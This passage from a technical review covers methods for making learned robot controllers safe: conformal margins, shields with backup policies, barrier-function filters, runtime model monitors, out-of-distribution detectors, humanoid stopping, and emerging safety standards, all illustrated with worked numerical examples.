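A more basic difficulty is that using the margin changes the policy. A drone that keeps farther from walls flies different paths, and its errors on those paths may be different too. For this reason, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states its conformal certificate only for a fixed policy. The power-grid study has the same problem because its calibration runs didn't include the margin. Its assumption therefore holds only approximately once the margin is in use.

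*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with the problem by enlarging the margin after each update. If $q_j$ is the old margin and $\pi_j$ and $\pi_{j+1}$ are the old and new policies, the new margin has to be at least

$$q_j + \beta_T\,\|\pi_{j+1} - \pi_j\|_\infty,$$

where $\beta_T$ limits how much a change in the policy can alter a run of $T$ steps. In a closed loop where small errors grow, $\beta_T$ can be very large, and the drone may then have no path that is far enough from every wall.

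Conformal prediction can also allow for a difference between the simulator and the world. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) trains a network to predict whole runs, computes every path the network could predict, and widens this set by a conformal margin. If the total variation distance between the simulator and the world is 0.1 and the permitted failure rate is 15%, the margin has to cover about 95% of the simulated errors instead of 85%. At the same distance, no margin is large enough if the permitted rate is 10% or less. The method shows how a given distance affects the guarantee, but the user has to supply the distance.

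### From a simple quadrotor model to a full one

Sometimes engineers can derive a limit on $\varepsilon$ from the structure of the robot. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) does this for a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. The policy trains on a simple model in which the quadrotor instantly tilts to whatever angle the policy commands. In the full model, a separate controller takes time to turn the quadrotor to that angle.

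If the tilt were always exactly as commanded, the two models would produce the same motion. The proof therefore limits the tilt error at each step, converts it into a total variation distance for that step, and adds up these distances over the run. The probability that the full quadrotor stays safe is at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D).$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability in the simple model, and $L$ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the next position and velocity. The initial tilt error is $e_0$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of an error that remains after one step. The total change in the commanded tilt over the run is at most $D$, and $\beta$ is how much of that change turns into error.

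With the invented values $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.1$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, $e_0 = 0$ and $D = 1$, the guarantee is 87.5%. If the policy changes its commands ten times as much over the run, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

In the experiment, the quadrotor had to reach a point on the edge of the safe region without crossing the edge. Rabiei and colleagues tested many settings of the tilt controller, with 100 starts for each. Failures occurred only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped. The other settings had no failures, which supports an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate of any one of them.

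This agrees with the theorem's prediction that better tilt control makes the transfer safer, but it doesn't test the bound, because the researchers didn't calculate the constants. $L$ has no finite value for the quadrotor as they describe it, because their equations contain no random disturbance. Even a tiny tilt error is certain to lead to a different next state, so the total variation distance for that step is 1. The theorem suits a quadrotor in gusty air better, because random gusts make the distributions of next states for slightly different tilts overlap.

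### Why a limit on expected cost is not enough

Rabiei and colleagues trained their policy with *constrained reinforcement learning*, which maximizes the reward while limiting the expected total of a separate cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t)\right] \le d.$$

A common method subtracts $\lambda c$ from the reward at each step, where $c$ is the cost, and raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above its limit. In Brunke and colleagues' terms, this only encourages the agent to satisfy the constraint.

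Suppose an unsafe step has a cost of 1, a safe step has a cost of 0, and $d$ is 0.1. A policy meets the limit if one run in ten has a single unsafe step, and also if one run in a thousand has a hundred of them, so the limit doesn't restrict how bad a particular run can be. It does imply that at most 10% of runs contain a violation, since each such run has a cost of at least 1, but with $d=5$ every run could contain one.

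The expectation also applies only to the training environment. If the distribution of runs shifts by a total variation distance of 0.01, the expected number of unsafe steps in a 1,000-step run can rise by as much as 10.

A trained policy may not meet the limit that the theory assumes. The theorem for the quadrotor requires an expected total of at most 0.025 unsafe steps per run. The training program instead applied the 0.025 limit to the average cost per step, which would allow five or more unsafe steps in a 200-step run. CPO can also fail to keep a policy within its constraint, as it sometimes did in the tests with the simulated seven-joint arm.

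### Estimating very rare failures

Counting is impractical for failures that occur once in a million runs. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by simulating difficult conditions more often than they really occur, then correcting for this. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of conditions $x$, and $q(x)$ is their probability in the test, the estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

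Suppose gust strength follows a bell curve, and a drone crashes only when a gust is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average. This happens about once in a million runs. If the test centers its gusts on that threshold, half of the runs crash, and each crash gets a tiny weight in the estimate. The crash rate estimated from a thousand such runs has a typical error of about 7%. Ordinary simulation would need about 180 million runs to be as precise.

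The weights are essential, which is why engineers can't estimate a failure rate just by counting the failures an adversary finds.

*Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare failure into more common stages. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, such as a walking robot tilting 10 degrees, one in ten of those reaches 20 degrees, and so on through six stages, the failure rate is one in a million. The simulator saves the runs that reach each stage and restarts many copies from that point. This works when failures build up gradually, but it can miss sudden ones, such as when a robot that has been walking normally steps on ice.

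Importance sampling can also miss failures. If a sensor fault can crash the drone in calm air, a test that concentrates on strong gusts may never produce that crash. The estimate will then be too low, and the small spread in the results will make it look reliable.

Both methods depend on the simulator modeling rare conditions correctly. If the standard deviation of the real gusts is 20% larger than in the simulator, the drone crashes about 37 times as often as estimated, however many runs went into the estimate. Real trials can help correct a simulator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that pairs real and simulated runs. It needs up to a quarter fewer real runs when the paired results are strongly correlated, but no fewer when the correlation is near zero. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, a few hundred real trials will almost certainly contain no failures to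 compare with the simulated ones.

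## Backup controllers and safety filters that act during operation

A robot can be safe even if its learned policy is not, as long as a *shield* checks each action before the robot carries it out. The shield replaces any action that could lead to harm with one from a *backup policy*, a controller that only has to keep the robot safe, even if it does the task badly. Engineers then have to prove that the shield and the backup policy work, but they don't have to prove anything about the learned policy.

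In the 1990s, before deep learning, control engineers proposed a similar design called the *simplex architecture*. It was meant for upgrading the software of a running system while a trusted controller was ready to take over.

### How a shield decides

Suppose a learned policy drives a car, and the backup policy brakes fully until the car stops. The shield repeats four steps:

1. The learned policy proposes an action, such as keeping the current speed.
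2. The shield uses a model of the car to predict the state this action would lead to.
3. It simulates the backup policy from that state and checks whether the car would stop in time.
4. If so, the car carries out the proposed action. If not, it carries out the backup's action.

The learned policy gets control back as soon as one of its proposals passes the check.

Now suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s with 12 meters of clear road ahead. The shield assumes that the brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s², so it calculates a stopping distance of 10 meters. If it checks ten times a second, keeping the current speed for one step uses up 1 meter and leaves 11, so the shield allows it. The next step leaves exactly 10 meters, which is still enough. A third would leave 9, so the car brakes and stops just at the obstacle. (A real shield would add a margin.)

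On ice, the brakes slow the car by only 2.5 m/s², so it needs 20 meters. The shield still assumes 5 m/s² and allows the same two steps. The car then brakes with 10 meters left and hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \cdot 2.5 \cdot 10} = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.1 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 25 km/h. The shield worked as designed, but its model of the brakes was wrong.

Engineers could assume a braking deceleration of 2.5 m/s² everywhere. The car would then be safe on this ice, but it would have to drive more slowly on dry roads. With 12 meters of clear road ahead, its highest allowed speed would fall from 11.0 to 7.7 m/s.

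### A proof that doesn't depend on the learned policy

This method is called *model predictive shielding*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proves that it keeps a robot safe forever under certain assumptions. The proof uses an invariant set of safe states, which the robot never leaves while the backup policy is in control. For the car, these are the states in which it is standing still. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy can bring the robot from it into the invariant set within $N$ steps without passing through an unsafe state.

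Suppose the robot is in a recoverable state. There are two cases:

- The proposed action leads to another recoverable state. The shield allows it, so the next state is recoverable.
- The proposed action leads to a state that is not recoverable. The shield uses the backup's action instead. The backup could already bring the robot to safety from the current state, so it can also do so from the next state along that path.

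The next state is therefore always recoverable, and the same argument applies at every later step. The proof works even for a policy that picks its actions at random, and it doesn't depend on whether the robot met any of these states in training.

The theorem assumes that the robot starts in the invariant set, that its sensors are accurate, and that the shield uses an exact model of how each action changes the state. The last assumption is false for the car on ice.

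Bastani's backup policy combines a *recovery policy*, which brings the robot to rest, with a second part that keeps it at rest. The recovery policy can itself be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. If it would handle a state badly, the shield detects this beforehand in simulation and keeps the robot out of that state. A poor recovery policy therefore makes the robot less useful but not less safe.

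Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move to the right without letting its pole tilt more than 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees). Bastani trained the policies on runs of 200 steps and then tested them on runs of 1,000. The shield raised the share of visited states in which the pole was within its limit from almost zero to 100%, although the cart didn't travel as far. A version without the recovery policy was also safe but hardly moved.

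For this cart, the proof that the backup can hold the pole up uses approximate equations of motion, so strictly speaking the guarantee applies only to those equations.

### Working out the safe actions in advance

A shield can also look up the safe actions instead of simulating the backup at every step. If there are finitely many states, a program can find these actions in advance. It first marks the unsafe states. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until nothing changes. Every unmarked state has at least one safe action, and the shield blocks the unsafe ones. This is easy for a five-by-five grid with one lava square. But with ten possible values for each of the 36 numbers that describe the Go1's motion, there would be $10^{36}$ states, which is too many to check.

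A barrier-function filter uses a formula instead of a list of states. It doesn't switch to a separate backup policy, but changes the proposed action $\pi(x_t)$ as little as possible:

$$\min_u \; |u - \pi(x_t)|^2 \quad \text{such that } h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t) \text{ for every allowed disturbance,}$$

where $h$ is a barrier function.

Take the drone that has to stay within 1 meter of the middle of a corridor, with gusts of up to 0.1 meters per step. With $h = 1 - |x|$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the condition becomes

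$$|x + u| \le 0.4 + 0.5\,|x|.$$

If the drone is 0.2 meters to the right of the middle and the policy proposes moving 0.2 meters farther right, the filter leaves the action alone. At 0.9 meters, the move must end no more than 0.85 meters to the right of the middle, so the filter changes the same proposal to a move of 0.05 meters to the left.

Such a filter usually intervenes more gently than a shield that switches to full braking. But using one first requires finding $h$ and proving that a permitted action always exists. At the edge of the corridor, for example, the drone must be able to move 0.1 meters back toward the middle in one step. If its motors can move it only 0.05 meters, the filter has no permitted action to choose.

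### Shields for random disturbances

If gusts are random, a single simulation of the backup doesn't prove much, because the next gust may be different. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, therefore run $K$ simulations with different random disturbances and allow the proposed action only if the backup succeeds in all of them. They choose $K$ so that

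$$(1-\epsilon)^K \le \delta.$$

This is the formula for test runs without failures. If the true chance that the backup fails is $\epsilon$ or more, the shield wrongly allows the action with a probability of at most $\delta$. With both set to 5%, it needs 59 simulations per action. (The published setting of 0.95 appears to be a misprint, because it would require only one.)

The theorem assumes that the disturbances are limited in size, that the shield can sample them from the correct distribution, and that there is a limit to how abruptly the robot's motion can change with its state and action.

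They tested this shield on the cart and on a simulated bicycle that steers around two obstacles. They then made the tasks harder, for example by increasing the obstacles' radius from 0.05 to 0.2 and adding random errors to the bicycle's actions. The shielded policies stayed safe in all 100 runs of each setting, so the failure rate in each is probably no more than about 3%. The unshielded policies did very poorly in the harder versions, and the unshielded bicycle policy usually crashed even in the original version.

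The shield made the bicycle safer, but in about half of the original runs it also stopped the bicycle from making further progress, probably because an obstacle was in the way. With the enlarged obstacles, the backup was in control almost all the time.

The simulations also take time. The table compares the method with an earlier one that gives similar guarantees.

| $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ | Simulations per action | Time per action | Time per action, earlier method |
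|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 0.15 s | 12 s |
| 5% | 59 | 0.39 s | 57 s |
| 1% | 459 | 3.03 s | 1,958 s |

The Go1's policy has to choose an action every 0.02 seconds, so even 0.15 seconds is too slow. But the simulations are independent, so a graphics card could run many of them at once, as it does during training.

There is a bigger problem with long runs. A 5% risk at each step adds up to 100% after 20 steps, so the guarantee soon stops being informative. To keep the risk for a whole run below $\epsilon$, the theorem reduces the permitted risk at step $t$ to

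$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2},$$

and reduces $\delta$ in the same way. For an overall limit of 5%, a single action at step 1,000 would then require about 570 million simulations. Bastani and colleagues expect people to use constant values instead and accept a guarantee for each step. The real risk may be much lower than the limit, as it seems to have been in their experiments, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

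Still, checking actions one at a time can take far less computation than verifying a whole policy in advance. An earlier verifier took about 24 minutes to check 25 steps of a cart policy, and its running time grew about a hundredfold when the number of steps rose from 10 to 20.

### Checking the model during operation

A shield could also compare its model's predictions with what the robot actually does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, by Fulton and Platzer, describes a version called Justified Speculative Control. It starts with a computer-checked proof that a set of rules keeps a system safe as long as the system obeys certain equations of motion. A program then turns the rules and equations into two tests. The *controller monitor* checks whether the rules permit a proposed action, and the *model monitor* checks whether the last step agreed with the equations.

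Their example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it. The follower may accelerate toward the leader for the next $T$ seconds only if

$$g + vT - \tfrac{1}{2}BT^2 - \frac{(v - BT)^2}{2A} \ge 0.$$

Here $g$ is the gap and $v$ is the rate at which it grows, which is negative when the cars are getting closer. $B$ is the follower's acceleration and $A$ is how strongly it can brake. The first three terms give the gap after $T$ seconds, and the last term is the distance the follower then needs to stop closing in. This formula replaces the shield's prediction and simulation.

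Fulton and Platzers' theorem guarantees safety, even during training, as long as the equations are accurate. They trained two agents with Q-learning, using a table of values instead of a neural network, and tested each from 12,848 starting states. The results after 100,000 training steps were:

| | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
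| With the monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The agent with the monitors also had no crashes after 1,000 training steps, when it had learned very little and still lost the leading car from 96% of the starting states.

The researchers also violated the theorem's assumption by shifting the car's position slightly in 5% of steps. The agent with the monitors then crashed from five starting states, compared with 10,561 for the other agent. When the model monitor detected a mismatch, the agent was free to choose any action, because the proof no longer showed which ones were safe. Rewarding it for returning to conditions that matched the model helped a little when the shifts were frequent. With shifts in half of all steps, this reward cut crashes from 41 to 34.

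A model monitor can warn too late. While the car in the earlier example drives across the ice at a constant speed, its motion agrees with the model, and the mismatch appears only when it brakes. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car has slowed by 0.25 m/s instead of the predicted 0.5 m/s, but by then it has 9 meters left and needs 19 to stop.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

For camera images, engineers can use an *out-of-distribution detector*, which estimates whether an input is unlike the training data, because a monitor can't predict the next image from equations of motion.

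One common design is an *ensemble*, a group of $M$ networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The detector measures how much they disagree,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(f_i(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is their average output, and raises an alarm if $s(x)$ is above a threshold. Another design gives a single network a second output that estimates its own error.

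These detectors are learned functions too, so they can extrapolate as badly as the policy. Suppose five versions of the stopping-distance network, all trained at speeds of up to 10 m/s, continue in straight lines beyond that speed, with slopes between 1.75 and 1.85. At 20 m/s, their predictions range from 27.5 to 28.5 meters, so they agree to within a meter even though the correct answer is 40 meters. A second output that estimates the error would have the same weakness, because the training data doesn't determine its value at 20 m/s.

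Disagreement among the networks could even shrink as inputs become less familiar. If their outputs revert to a constant, as Kang and colleagues often observed, networks trained on the same labels would tend to revert to the same constant.

The experiments on robots and games are consistent with this concern. The Go2's camera gate missed corrupted images about eight times as often when the type of corruption was new. Disagreement among the CoinRun agents worked best as a warning one step ahead, which was usually too late.

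False alarms are much easier to measure than missed detections. Engineers can run the detector on familiar inputs it hasn't trained on and set the threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of them. To measure how often it misses unfamiliar inputs, they need examples of such inputs, and they can collect only the kinds they have thought of. A detector that catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs in a test set may therefore catch a much smaller share of a new kind.

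False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. A detector that checks fifty times a second with a false alarm rate of 0.1% raises an average of three false alarms a minute. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of normal inputs, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A robot that stopped at every alarm would get little done. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar inputs.

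### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An alarm is useful only if the robot can respond safely. A robot arm bolted to the floor can often lock its joints and cut the power, but a standing humanoid doing the same would fall over. Without correction, a humanoid whose center of mass is 1 meter above its feet goes from leaning by 1 degree to leaning by 30 degrees in about 1.3 seconds. A drone that switches off its motors at a height of 20 meters hits the ground at about 20 m/s.

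A humanoid robot standing still is in an unstable equilibrium, so a tiny push grows into a fall unless a controller keeps correcting its balance. A backup policy that makes the robot stand still therefore needs power, working sensors and a working computer, and it may not be usable if any of these has failed.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes this problem in the company's humanoid robot, Digit. An early version relied on a safety controller outside the robot, and if the two lost contact, the robot fell. The company later added an onboard safety controller, a dedicated industrial computer that can take over if the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a *category 1 stop*, which keeps the motors powered until the robot comes to a controlled stop. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this lets Digit stop without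 falling over.

Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller's safety functions meet *performance level d*. Under the machine safety standard ISO 13849-1, a safety function at this level should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. That figure applies to the system that triggers and carries out the safety function and doesn't estimate how often the robot would fall on an unfamiliar floor.

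Even with these additions, Digit had to work behind physical barriers. The company's new model, Digit 5, is designed to work near people without barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It detects people with sensors and AI, then stops or sits down if necessary. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. It can also stand still or move out of the way.

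Kneeling makes sense because it lowers the robot's center of mass and gives it more contact with the floor, so it won't fall as far if something else goes wrong. But the robot still has to control its movement until it is down, and a person standing very close could be in its way.

It also has to detect the person. Agility Robotics says that developers should measure how well the AI that does this performs, find out when it fails and keep monitoring it after deployment, but the company's account gives no error rates. Claims Journal reports that the company's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. Since the earlier models worked behind barriers, those hours provide little evidence about how often Digit 5 would fail to detect someone. Claims Journal also reports that humanoids with legs are less predictable than similar robots on wheels and pose a bigger risk near people.

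### When there is no backup

A shield protects a robot only while the robot is in a recoverable state. Fulton and Platzer excluded starting states in which even full braking could not prevent a crash, because no controller could have helped there. The car on ice was in such a state from the beginning. Even if it had braked at once, with all 12 meters left, it would have hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s.

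Some maneuvers also pass through states in which the robot can't stop. A robot that jumps over a gap has almost no control over where it lands once it is in the air. A shield could simulate the whole jump before takeoff and treat the landing as part of the backup. The guarantee would then depend on a correct model of the ground on the far side, which the robot hasn't touched yet.

Limited vision creates a similar problem, because the shield can't simulate obstacles that the robot hasn't detected. In a version of the bicycle task with a laser scanner, Bastani and colleagues had the shield allow an action only if the bicycle could still stop within the area visible to the scanner. This works for walls, but a person could step into the path after the check, so the shield would also have to assume a limit on how fast people move.

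On rubble or in strong wind, the robot may have no state in which it can safely wait. In that case, a shield can't guarantee safety, but engineers can still lower the risk, for example by making the robot slower or lighter or by keeping people away.

### What standards and regulations require

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers designs of this kind, called *run-time assurance*, for aircraft systems that contain complex functions. A monitor checks the complex function and switches to a simpler recovery function when the aircraft approaches a safety limit. As with a shield, the evidence for safety can then depend mainly on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

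Robots that have to keep themselves upright don't yet have a finished international safety standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) excludes them from its working draft for ordinary industrial mobile robots. A separate document, ISO 25785-1, will cover them, whether they have legs or wheels, and ISO lists it as a committee draft under review. It applies only to industrial environments, so it wouldn't cover home robots. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a planned European version that excludes several hazards, such as extreme climates and loads like molten metal.

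In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027. It requires an outside body to take part in assessing safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning. This requirement could apply to a learned person detector that triggers a stop, but might not apply to a walking policy that performs no safety function of its own.

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on April 1, 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Software can enforce such a limit whatever speed the learned policy outputs, but the robot still has to keep its balance while slowing down. The standards also require each whole-body motion calculation to finish within 20 milliseconds, which leaves little time for a shield that has to run before every action.

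Many of the other requirements are minimum levels of performance. For example, a robot should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm. These minimums make products easier to compare, but a robot that fails one attempt in ten would still pass.

On December 2, 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including standards for electrical and mechanical safety, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026).

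Research has been slow to take up existing standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer dealt with standards. A company that wants to use one of these methods in a product may therefore have to work out for itself how the research results count as evidence under a standard.
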